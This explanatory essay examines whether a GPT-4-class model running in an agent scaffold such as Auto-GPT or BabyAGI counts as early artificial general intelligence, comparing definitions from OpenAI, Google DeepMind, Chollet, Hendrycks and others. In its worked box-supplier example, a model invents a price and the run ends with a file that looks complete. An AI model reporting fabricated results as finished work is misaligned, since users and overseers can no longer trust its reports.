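# Could a GPT-4-class model in an agent scaffold count as early artificial general intelligence?

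## GPT-4-class models, agent scaffolds and how the question arose

GPT-4 is a large language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. Within weeks, developers were running it inside short programs that gave it a goal, let it search the web and write files, kept notes between requests, and called it repeatedly until the job was done or someone stopped the program. Two of these programs, Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, became famous that April. Some people who watched them asked whether a model in such a program might already be an early, weak form of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term loosely means an AI system that is competent at most of what people can do, rather than at one kind of task. Much of the disagreement over the question arises because people define AGI in quite different ways.

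People also disagree partly because they are judging different things. Some mean the language model alone, while others mean the model together with the software around it, and the two can differ widely in what they can do.

### What the model does on one call

A language model takes in text and continues it one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. This repeats until an end marker comes up or the reply reaches a length limit. The model computes these probabilities using its weights, which are numbers set during training that don't change during use. The context window is the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once.

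The model retains nothing from a call after it ends. A chat program can refer back to the start of a conversation only because it resends the whole conversation with each new message. The model also can only return text. It can return the words "search the web for box suppliers", but another program has to read those words and perform the search. For this reason, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) argue in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that a language model becomes an agent only when the software around it supplies, at a minimum, memory to carry state between calls and tools to act on an environment.

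### Which models count as GPT-4-class

GPT-4-class models are about as capable as GPT-4 and its successors GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, released between March 2023 and mid-2024. The class includes some rivals, such as Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. It excludes "reasoning models", which developers train by reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

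Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, rates all these models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that combines scores from many standard tests.

| Model | Release | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | June 2023 | 113.0 | 105.1–117.6 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 123.0–128.8 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 |
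| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed by definition |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Only the differences between models' values are meaningful, because Epoch AI set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It also refits the whole index as new results come in, so a model's value may change slightly from one edition to the next. The intervals for the three GPT-4 models overlap so much that the index gives little reason to rank them, which is a fair argument for treating them as one class. GPT-4 also held the top place for roughly a year, by the count in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), while the next-longest stretch, by o1, was a little over three months. People who built agents on GPT-4 in 2023 were therefore using the strongest model there was.

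By 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored about 36 points above GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, nearly three times the 13-point gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain seemed to go with a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the research group METR. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate (usually 50%), measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If that ratio held over the whole stretch, which is a strong assumption, 36 points would mean about seven doublings, or tasks more than a hundred times as long.

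### Inside a scaffold

AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles, describes scaffolding as code built around a language model to augment what it can do, excluding anything that alters the model's internals. It also describes a scaffold as any structure that calls a language model as a subroutine. The second description is more helpful because it shows that the ordinary program controls the process and the model is a function it calls.

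Before each call, the scaffold assembles a prompt from standing instructions, the user's goal, a description of the available tools and as much recent history as will fit. The model's reply specifies an action in an agreed format, and the scaffold turns this into a real tool call, such as a web search or a command on a computer, and captures the result. The scaffold also keeps text in external memory and may put it back into a later prompt. In 2023 this memory was often a vector database, which stores passages as lists of numbers so that a program can fetch the ones closest in meaning to a query. A task list holds the remaining subtasks, many of which the model generated on earlier calls. A stopping rule ends the run when the model's output marks the goal as met, a check passes, or the run reaches a limit on steps or spending.

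Let M be the model, G the goal and Sₜ everything the scaffold has stored by step t. At each step, the scaffold builds a prompt P(G, Sₜ), and the model returns a reply rₜ = M(P(G, Sₜ)). The scaffold then carries out the action in rₜ, observes a result oₜ, and writes a new store Sₜ₊₁ from Sₜ, rₜ and oₜ. M doesn't change during a run, so anything the agent gains from experience is stored in S and can affect the model's next reply only through the prompt.

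By 2026 many writers had switched from "scaffold" to "harness". In *Harness Engineering*, a source-code study of eleven coding agents, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) credit a series of engineering posts from the software company LangChain with popularising the formula "agent = model + harness" early that year. They treat the two words as near-synonyms, but use "scaffold" for the structural code and "harness" for the finished product that contains it. Gertler and colleagues find that this distinction fails in practice, because a running system keeps rebuilding the prompts and tool definitions that are supposed to belong to the scaffold. The choice of word does not affect the argument about AGI, but it can cause confusion because testers also use "harness" for the software that runs a finished agent through a benchmark.

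*What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) identifies the essential parts of a harness by removing one at a time. Without the loop, the system answers once and stops. Without tools, the model can't perceive or change anything outside its context window. Without context management, results accumulate and the useful ones become hard to find. If every safeguard depends on the model following its instructions, with no external spending limit, test or fixed rule, the system can still act, but nobody can tell whether it did what it reported.

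An agent scaffold can be very short. The smallest program that Barbaste and colleagues examined, mini-SWE-agent, has roughly 100 lines, a single tool (a command line) and limits on steps and cost. Its results on a standard set of software repairs are in the same range as those of programs about a thousand times larger. However, the developers reported these results themselves, for different models and at different dates.

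### One task, step by step

Suppose a user types: find three suppliers of recycled cardboard boxes in Leeds and save their prices to a file.

On the first call, the prompt contains the goal, the instructions and a list of four tools: search, open page, write file and finish. There is no history yet. The model returns a search query in the required format. The scaffold runs the search, gets ten links, and adds the query and the links to the history.

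The second call starts afresh, so the scaffold sends the model the goal again, now with ten links underneath. The model returns a request to open one of them. The page is long, so the scaffold passes it to the model in a separate call, with an instruction to extract the prices, and keeps only the short answer. It then records in external memory that supplier A charges 62p a box. A few more rounds produce a price for supplier B.

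Supplier C lists no prices, so the model generates a new subtask, filling in the firm's quote form, and the scaffold adds it to the task list. The designer's permission settings determine what happens next. Gertler and colleagues give the example of a browser agent that searches and reads automatically but needs the user's approval to submit an outside form.

If the user refuses, the model may request a search for another supplier, or it may return a price for C that appears on no page. A bare loop handles both replies the same way, so the invented price goes into the file, the model requests "finish", and the run ends with a file that looks complete. To catch the error, the scaffold needs a verifier, which is anything that checks a proposed step or answer. Here it could reopen each page and look for the number. Gertler and colleagues include such a check in their example agent, comparing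 its final claims with the pages it cites.

### How quickly the window fills

Every step adds text to the model's context window, which is usually given as 8,192 tokens for the standard version of GPT-4 at launch. If the standing instructions and the model's reply take up 1,500 tokens, and each step adds 700 tokens of requests and results, the window has room for nine steps.

From then on the scaffold has to drop text, shorten it, or move it to external memory and retrieve what looks relevant. If it drops the oldest text, the record of an early failed search may go, and the model may well propose the same search again. A summary saves room but can leave out a detail that a later step needs. Retrieval works only when the query resembles the stored note. A well-designed scaffold repeats the goal in every prompt so that it cannot be lost with the old history.

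Longer runs also cost more money, because the model keeps no state between steps and the scaffold has to resend the accumulated history each time. That history is 700 tokens at step two and 1,400 at step three. Over eleven steps, the scaffold resends 38,500 tokens in total, though the steps produce only 7,700 tokens of new material. The later GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o raised the limit to 128,000 tokens, enough for about 180 steps of this size.

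### Auto-GPT and BabyAGI

*BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023) reports that Toran Bruce Richards, whose company applies video-game techniques in other fields, uploaded Auto-GPT on March 30, 2023. Programs of this type connected GPT-4 to online services and to a vector database for external memory. Yohei Nakajima, a venture investor who was new to publishing code, was working on something similar. He had noticed people using ChatGPT as a start-up "co-founder" to write business plans and marketing copy, and thought GPT-4 might be able to run a company by itself. A friend who saw his post about the prototype called it "babyAGI", and the name stuck. Nakajima decided only after that that it would work better as an agent for tasks than as an autonomous founder.

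So the letters "AGI" in the program's name came from a friend's nickname, not from any test of what it could do. Kahn wrote that BabyAGI was not AGI, but he was comparing it with the all-powerful AI of science fiction, a standard that no weak or early form could meet. More tellingly, he reported that Nakajima's original version did not execute its own responses. Other developers, including a team at LangChain, wrote the versions that acted on the internet. By the test that de Macedo later proposed, the original would not count as a harness, because it gave the model no means of altering anything outside itself.

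Users posted videos of BabyAGI looking for sales prospects, and others had Auto-GPT research new products or prepare for podcasts. Several people used such programs to write, test and debug software. People chose which demonstrations to share, so these examples are evidence that something worked at least once, but little evidence of how often it did. The more credible reports of usefulness, for example in market research, mostly involved work that GPT-4 or a chatbot with web search could already do if a person kept prompting it.

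Auto-GPT got caught in loops, went off on tangents and left jobs unfinished, and users had to supervise it. OpenAI also charged for each turn of a loop. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Kahn that large accidental bills were the most immediate risk. The limits of the context window probably account for some of the looping and wandering. Invented facts come from the model, but a loop makes them more harmful because a false line in the notes reappears in later prompts, where it looks exactly like an observation. Ordinary mistakes also compound. If each step has a 95% chance of success and errors are never corrected, a 20-step job succeeds about 36% of the time and a 50-step job about 8%.

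In March 2023, Microsoft researchers had already argued in the "Sparks" paper that GPT-4 could be viewed as an early AGI, even without an agent loop. Some enthusiasts reasoned that GPT-4 mainly lacked long-term memory and access to information, which a scaffold supplies, and that patient tinkering would solve the remaining problems. Etzioni thought the new agents could be much more powerful than the models alone. According to AISafety.info, some people expected progress in scaffolding to be almost trivial and perhaps to lead to AGI, but this has not happened so far.

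### Three cases to keep apart

Auto-GPT in April 2023 combined a GPT-4-class model with a scaffold that was a few weeks old. The same model in a 2026 scaffold is a different system, and so is a 2026 frontier model in that newer scaffold. People discussing "GPT-4 agents" easily switch from one of these systems to another, but evidence about one may be of very little use in judging the others.

The failures of 2023 don't show what a GPT-4-class model would do in better software. Gertler and colleagues cite several-fold differences in the scores of individual models, including GPT-4, when run in different harnesses. In one of these comparisons, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, solved one of 50 mobile-software tasks in one coding harness and six in another. The exact ratio deserves little weight because the counts are small and the comparison did not equalise computing effort. Still,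 the lower score would have been a poor guide to how the model performed in the better harness.

Successes in 2026 are no better as evidence about GPT-4. Claude Fable 5 scores 36 index points higher than GPT-4, so a run with it may succeed because the model recovers from a mistake that would have made GPT-4 fail, and the scaffold may have contributed nothing to the recovery.

The obvious test is to run a GPT-4-class model in a 2026 scaffold. Gertler and colleagues point out, however, that developers now train some models together with particular harnesses, so a new scaffold may suit an old model badly. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, has 43 tools in the version that Barbaste and colleagues studied. If each description took 150 tokens, the full list would take 6,450, nearly four-fifths of the original GPT-4's context window, though Claude Code loads some descriptions only on demand.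 If GPT-4 did well in such a scaffold, that would be decent evidence that the software of 2023 had been holding it back, but a poor result could be due as much to the mismatch as to the model.

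## What definitions of AGI require of a scaffolded model

Even a well-run trial of GPT-4 in a 2026 scaffold would not settle whether the system was AGI, because people can agree about what a system did and still disagree about what to call it. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, describes the dispute over the "Sparks" paper as one in which the two sides largely agreed on what GPT-4 had done but argued over whether it counted as general intelligence.

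*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) credits Mark Gubrud with an early definition in 1997. Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* traces the term to Ben Goertzel, who used it around 2007 as a contrast to "narrow" AI that can do only a small range of tasks. Most well-known definitions don't mention scaffolds, so readers have to infer whether each one applies to the model alone or to the whole system, whether it allows tools and external memory, and how well a GPT-4-class model meets it.

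### Achieving goals in many environments

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned the idea into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here π is the agent, and V(π, μ) is its expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simpler environments carry more weight. An environment that needs a 20-bit program counts about a thousandth as much as one that needs a 10-bit program.

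An agent in this sense is anything that turns a history of observations and rewards into a next action. The formula doesn't depend on what is inside the agent, so a core model and its scaffold count as one agent, including any tools and external memory. A GPT-4-class model that answers once and stops can achieve little in an environment that takes many steps. Running the model in a loop raises its expected reward wherever it helps to act, look at the result and act again. External memory helps further where success depends on information that has dropped out of the context window. A bad scaffold can also lower the score, for instance by repeating a failed search until the run ends.

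However, the formula gives every agent a score without setting a threshold for AGI. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which treats progress in AI as a rise in this score, therefore calls it hypothetical. Program lengths also depend on the abstract computer that runs the programs, and *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) points out that a suitable choice of computer can make any software agent optimal. The definition still allows a rough comparison, by which GPT-4 is probably more intelligent in a working scaffold than without one.

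### Doing people's work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The word "systems" covers a scaffolded model, and the definition doesn't rule out tools, which human workers also use. "Highly autonomous" more or less requires a scaffold, since a model alone can only return text and wait for the next call. A bare GPT-4-class model therefore fails the autonomy requirement, however good its work is. Auto-GPT had some autonomy, but its users had to supervise it, and it could do only a tiny part of the work people are paid for.

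Systems much stronger than GPT-4 have not clearly met OpenAI's definition. Around the start of 2026, Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, disagreed in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence because the model could not yet do some useful cognitive work, such as managing a profitable vending machine. Todd takes the definition to mean that employers would rather hire the AI than a person for almost any job, and he considers it clearly unmet. Aguilera Briones is more cautious and leaves the economic question open until there is evidence that AI is replacing labour. It is fairly safe to infer that a GPT-4-class model in a 2023 scaffold does not meet the definition, because nobody has produced such evidence for most kinds of work.

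Another tradition defines the goal as a system that can learn any job a human can. Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, argued in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005) for systems that "can learn and be taught to perform any of the thousands of jobs" people do. This test differs from OpenAI's in that a system that can't yet do any job would pass if it could learn them all. A bundle of a thousand special-purpose programs would fail.

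A scaffolded GPT-4-class model can keep what it learns on the job only as notes in external memory. Whether keeping such notes counts as learning is a separate dispute, but even if it does, no 2023 agent came close to learning to do jobs in general. Developers can also train the model further, but this changes its weights and produces a different core model.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists Gary Marcus's 2022 definition, which requires "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". A scaffold with a verifier can bring a model closer to that standard, but running the model in a loop without one compounds its errors.

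### Google DeepMind's levels

Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, replaced the single threshold with two axes, generality (the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard) and performance (how well it does compared with people). *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that the lowest AI level, "Emerging", requires performance "equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human". "Competent" means the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" means better than everyone.

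"Levels of AGI" is the only paper proposing a major definition that also applies a label containing "AGI" to models of GPT-4's generation. It classes ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI". Todd notes that the paper's 2025 update still rates AI as "Emerging", not yet "Competent". ChatGPT is a chat program, which is itself a very thin scaffold around a model, so its rating already covers slightly more than the model alone.

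Nothing in Google DeepMind's framework counts against a more elaborate scaffold, because the framework classifies systems by what they can do, regardless of how they do it. The abilities it requires include metacognitive ones, such as knowing when to ask a person for clarification, and a scaffold can prompt for these. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is an emerging AGI according to Google Deepmind*, the system has to be demonstrated but not deployed. A scaffold that nobody has built would not qualify, because there would be nothing to demonstrate. Todd makes a similar point against people who think current models only need the right scaffolding. Some of the gaps look to him like gaps in raw skill, and even if only scaffolding were missing, AGI would not exist until someone had built it.

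The "unskilled human" standard is easier to meet on some tasks than on others. An unskilled person can't translate a contract into Finnish or draft a tax memo, so GPT-4 beats that person without being especially good at either. But almost everyone can remember what a colleague asked for yesterday, and the bare model is much worse at this than an unskilled person. Whether the "Emerging" label fits therefore depends a good deal on how many tasks of each kind are included.

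Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that the framework classes every system as either "narrow" or "general". They propose five levels of generality, based on how many kinds of task an agent has mastered. An agent that could research products and write code, but little else, would rank somewhere in the middle rather than automatically counting as "general". The framework also lacks agreed tests. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up from Google, still points to a lack of empirical grounding and sets out a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

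### Learning new skills efficiently

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks of unfamiliar puzzles, defines a system's intelligence as "its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks" and rejects skill itself as the measure. In simplified form, a task that the system masters adds GD / (P + E) to its intelligence, where GD is the difficulty of the generalisation, P the relevant prior knowledge and E the experience gained while learning.

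The definition applies to a whole system, including its memory, so a scaffold is allowed. However, anything useful that a designer writes into the scaffold adds to P. Suppose a bare agent masters a new game with P at 2 and E at 8, in arbitrary units, so it scores GD/10. A designer then adds a page of hints about the game. The agent now masters it with E at 3, but P has risen to 12, so it scores GD/15. The hints have made the agent better at the game but less intelligent by this measure. GD would probably fall as well, since the game is now less new to the agent.

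A general-purpose scaffold adds much less to P, because its builder doesn't know which tasks are coming. If GPT-4 learned new tasks faster in such a scaffold, the system would have real intelligence by Chollet's measure. Aguilera Briones concludes that the generative systems of 2024 and 2025 don't qualify as AGI on this approach. One can infer that a GPT-4-class model would hardly qualify either. Joscha Bach, a long-standing AGI researcher, raised the same worry when he told George Musser, for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the whole internet.

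ARC Prize, which makes the benchmarks, says it aims to measure progress towards systems that acquire new skills efficiently. It also warns that a near-perfect score on its latest benchmark would not prove AGI.

### A battery of human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they divide cognition into ten abilities drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of human test results. Each ability is worth 10% of the total score, and 100% means AGI.

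| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The points come from narrower tests with fixed thresholds. For induction, testers give the AI pattern puzzles called Raven's matrices, once in words and once in pictures. An average result below the 50th human percentile earns no points, one from the 50th up to the 90th earns one point, and anything higher earns two. For story recall, the AI reads a new 3,000-word story and answers questions about it after 48 hours' worth of other experiences.

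The definition refers to "an AI", which could be a whole system, but many of the rules are meant to test the core model. Testers must switch off external tools when they test common sense, arithmetic, short-term recall of text, long-term storage and whether the model invents facts. They allow web search for current affairs. Long-term memory tests must run in a new session so that the model can't rely on its context window. The rules do not state whether an agent's own vector database counts as an external tool, but the paper treats retrieval as a way to cover up missing memory, so the authors would probably exclude it.

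Under these rules, a scaffold would add little to GPT-4's 27%. A more generous tester might add ten points for full marks in long-term storage and four more if search stopped the model from inventing facts, for a total of 41%. If a calculator and a code interpreter also brought mathematics up to full marks, the total would be 47%, still ten points below GPT-5's score under the stricter rules. These totals are upper limits, because 2023 scaffolds often retrieved the wrong note and repeated false ones.

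If the scaffold could also pass images and sound to separate specialist models, it might gain up to 20 more points and reach 67%. Most of the remaining shortfall would be in reasoning, working memory and speed. But much of the score would then come from the other models, making it unclear whether the system should be measured as a single intelligence.

GPT-4's score of 27% is also too low for the GPT-4 class as a whole. The original model scored zero on visual and auditory tasks because it couldn't process images or audio when tested. GPT-4o accepts images and speech and has a much longer context window, so it would probably score several points higher even without a scaffold.

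Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to giving all ten abilities equal weight, since a system could earn nine points for speed while being unable to retain anything between sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is a plain average, so a high score on one ability can offset a low score on another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero, because each scores zero on at least one ability.

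More fundamentally, human tests may not measure the same thing in machines as in people. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe reported that a program of about 960 lines, written as a student project, scored above the human average on some IQ tests by recognising a few common types of question. Abilities that go together in people may not go together in software, which is one reason Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten abilities equally and don't treat reasoning puzzles as a proxy for the rest. Banning tools also affects what a test measures. A reader of Todd's essay pointed out that a mathematician's ability varies enormously depending on whether they work without aids, with pencil and paper, or with mathematical software.

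### One unified system

The forecasting site Metaculus has a long-running question on when the first "weakly general AI" will appear. Its criteria require a "single unified software system" that can do all of the following:

- pass a fairly demanding Turing test;
- score at least 90% on a set of ambiguous-pronoun puzzles called Winograd schemas;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, a US college admission exam, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
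- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, from the screen alone, after less than 100 hours of play.

"Unified" here means that the system should be able, for example, to explain its answer to an exam question or report on its progress in the game. This requirement is meant to exclude a set of separate programs, each built for one test. A scaffold in which one core model runs everything could probably satisfy it, but a scaffold that handed the game to a network trained only to play it probably could not, even if a language model wrote the progress reports afterwards.

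GPT-4-class models could probably manage the exam questions, but the limit on training data is hard to meet for a model trained on much of the web. The game is the clearest obstacle because it requires exploring for a long time, using images, with very few rewards. Both judgments are inferences, but a GPT-4-class model is unlikely to pass all four tests, with or without a 2023 scaffold.

### The answers side by side

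In this table, "own verdict" marks a judgement that the definition's authors published themselves. Everything marked "inference" follows from their wording with varying certainty.

| Definition | Model or system? | Tools and external memory? | GPT-4-class model alone | GPT-4-class model in a scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter, *Universal Intelligence* | Any agent, so the whole system | Yes, as parts of the agent | Inference: low score, no yes or no | Inference: probably a higher score, no yes or no |
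| OpenAI's charter | Autonomous system | Yes, by implication | Inference: no | Inference: no |
| Any job a human can learn (Nilsson) | System | Not mentioned | Inference: no | Inference: no, even if notes count as learning |
| Morris and colleagues | System, whatever its mechanism | Yes, by implication | Own verdict: "Emerging AGI", below "Competent" | Inference: "Emerging AGI", no evidence of "Competent" |
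| Chollet, *On the Measure of Intelligence* | System | Yes, but built-in knowledge counts against it | Inference: weak | Inference: some gain at most, and hints can reduce the score |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | "An AI", though many tests isolate the model | Mostly no | Own verdict: 27% for GPT-4, so not AGI | Inference: close to 27% under the rules, up to 47% with memory, search and code |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One unified system | Yes, unless the parts are separate specialists | Inference: no | Inference: no |

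Adding a scaffold changes several scores but doesn't turn any "no" into a "yes", and the choice of definition matters more. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under a definition based purely on task performance. It did not hold under definitions based on levels, human-style test batteries or skill acquisition, and the economic definition gave no result. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so this is a worked example rather than an independent finding, though it matches the table fairly well.

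### Three senses of "early"

People who call a scaffolded GPT-4 "early AGI" may mean that it is low on a scale, that it is the first of its kind, or that it is an unfinished forerunner. For example, the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane was the first of its kind because it was an aeroplane, even though it flew badly. The gliders that they and others had tested before it were forerunners.

A claim that a system sits low on a scale is the easiest to defend but often the least informative. Even a very simple program gets some score on Legg and Hutter's formula. The meaning of a low place also depends on the scale. "Emerging" is by name a level *of* AGI, although Aguilera Briones observes that most older conceptions of AGI correspond to "Competent". Hendrycks and colleagues count only 100% on their scale as AGI, so GPT-4's 27% measures its progress towards AGI and doesn't make it a weak form of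 AGI.

An early AGI must still be an AGI. A scaffolded GPT-4-class model does not qualify under OpenAI's, Nilsson's or Metaculus's definition. It does qualify if "Emerging AGI" counts as AGI, or if generality is enough at any level of skill. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google takes the generality view, and told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language".

Only later events can confirm that Auto-GPT was a forerunner of AGI. It was one if researchers reach AGI by improving language-model agents, whatever its scores were, but not if they get there by an unrelated method. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) used the term "Embryonic AGI" for the best systems of its day, which matched or outperformed people on particular benchmarks. The term suggests that these systems would develop into AGI, which nobody could know in 2024.

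*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) ranks whole agents. It places "AutoGPT-class" agents at level 1, above fixed automation. These agents must handle at least three tools, with a success rate of at least 60% when conditions change slightly, but they don't improve themselves. Level 3, "Baby AGI", is for systems that keep improving in several domains and can extend themselves to new tools, and level 4 is "Full AGI". The program called BabyAGI would therefore rank at level 1 at most.

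The same system can therefore count as early AGI if "early" means low on a scale, not count if it means the first of its kind, and be too soon to judge if it means a forerunner. The "Sparks" paper's phrase, an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI, fits more than one of these readings. The real disagreement is over whether a weak or incomplete system already counts as AGI.

### Whether there is a yes-or-no answer

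Some writers think the question has no good answer. In a 2025 essay, *On Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School coined the phrase "jagged AGI" for systems that are superhuman at some tasks and worse than ordinary people at others. He was writing about newer reasoning models, but GPT-4's profile is even more uneven, with eight points for knowledge and zero for four other abilities. Mollick was willing to use the word "AGI" with a qualifier, but Hendrycks and colleagues drew the opposite lesson from similar unevenness, comparing a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts.

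Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who study the limits of AI, argued in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that no capability threshold brings sudden effects when a system crosses it, because firms and institutions need years to put a new ability to use. If they are right, whether a scaffolded GPT-4 counts as AGI would make little difference to the economy.

Cotra tries to avoid the term "AGI" because language models are already fairly general and fairly intelligent, so the term "practically begs to be watered down". She also thinks people interpret phrases such as "virtually all cognitive tasks" very differently. Her preferred milestone is a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems that could keep running and copying themselves if every human died. They would have to mine materials, make chips and maintain power stations. She does not believe a perfect scaffold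 is all that current agents lack, since they are still worse than people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory.

Jensen Huang of NVIDIA announced that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said he thought "we're there", but neither gave a definition or a test. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the AGI Society, a research organisation for the field, compared the model with a long list of proposals for testing AGI in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). These included the Turing test, Nilsson's employment test and a set of ten tasks from Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would take eight successes as strong evidence of generality. The paper found that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI" and that some of the proposed dimensions had never been tested on Astra.

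The combined successes of several systems don't show that any one of them is general. OpenAI had published a proposed proof from a more capable internal model at about the same time, and the AGI Society pointed out that Astra can't necessarily do everything that several systems can do between them. The same applies to the demonstrations of 2023, in which one agent researched products, another wrote code and a third prepared podcasts. These agents were different programs with different prompts.

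Some answers are still better than others, even without a test. Many useful words, such as "bald", have no sharp boundary but do have clear cases. A chess program is clearly not an AGI, and a system that could learn any job as well as a person clearly would be. Cotra refuses to argue over the word, but she still firmly judges that the systems of early 2026 fell far short of self-sufficiency. GPT-4 in any scaffold falls further short.

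Drawing the line at human level is not entirely arbitrary, though Goertzel told Musser that it is "an arbitrary point" on the scale of intelligence. Todd argues that an AI with narrower abilities than people remains a tool that makes them more productive, whereas one that can do nearly everything they can might act as an additional worker, with very different effects on the economy.

Much of the argument over AGI comes from ambiguity. People use one word for several things, and the disagreement goes away once they name the definition they mean. Any remaining vagueness can be handled by supervaluationism, a standard philosophical method that treats a statement as definitely true if it is true on every reasonable way of sharpening the vague word, and as definitely false if it is false on all of them. "GPT-4 in Auto-GPT could do most human work as well as a skilled adult" is false without any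 need for this method. "GPT-4 in Auto-GPT was an early AGI" is true on some sharpenings and false on others, so the method gives no definite verdict. Anyone who asserts it has to argue for a sharpening on which broad competence at a low level is enough.

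## The case that a scaffolded GPT-4-class model is early AGI

Anyone who calls GPT-4 in Auto-GPT an early AGI needs a reason to think that broad competence is enough, even at a low level. Some people point to the range of things GPT-4 could do. Others compare language models with individual people, who are also ignorant of most subjects and often wrong. A few rely much more on the scaffold, arguing that GPT-4 lacked only certain mental faculties and that a scaffold can supply them.

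### Breadth

The argument from breadth runs roughly like this:

1. A system has general intelligence if it can do many kinds of task, including tasks that nobody trained it for.
2. GPT-4-class models can do this, often about as well as people.
3. So these models have general intelligence, and are an early form of AGI.

The best-known version of this case is *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (March 2023), a report by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft on an early, text-only version of GPT-4. It uses a definition of intelligence that a group of psychologists endorsed in 1994, which covers reasoning, planning, problem-solving, abstract thought, understanding complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which compares AI testing with the psychology of intelligence, describes the report's main finding as GPT-4's ability to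 solve novel tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law.

Most of the evidence consisted of worked examples. GPT-4 wrote a proof in rhyming verse that there are infinitely many primes, navigated a text adventure and then drew a map of its rooms, and answered questions about what people in a social situation were thinking. When Bubeck and colleagues told the model that it could call functions such as SEARCH and CALC, it wrote calls to them, an ability that Auto-GPT's loop depends on.

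Examples like these show that a model can do something, but not how often it succeeds or how new the task was. The proof about primes appears in many textbooks, so the verse version mainly tests whether GPT-4 can rephrase a familiar argument. Readers who checked another of the report's proofs at first thought it was wrong, then agreed that it was basically right but skipped a step. Chollet's older objection also applies. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* summarises it, developers can use enough training data to give a model skill without giving it any general ability to reason. Outsiders could not search GPT-4's training data to see which tasks were effectively already in it.

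Bubeck and colleagues also reported failures, particularly in planning. GPT-4 made mistakes in short calculations when it answered immediately, and did better when it wrote out the steps. It also failed to write a poem whose last line reversed the words of the first, a task that requires choosing the first line with the last in mind. They attributed both failures to an inability to plan ahead. They said GPT-4 would also need, among other things, long-term memory, continual learning and a better sense of when it might be wrong.

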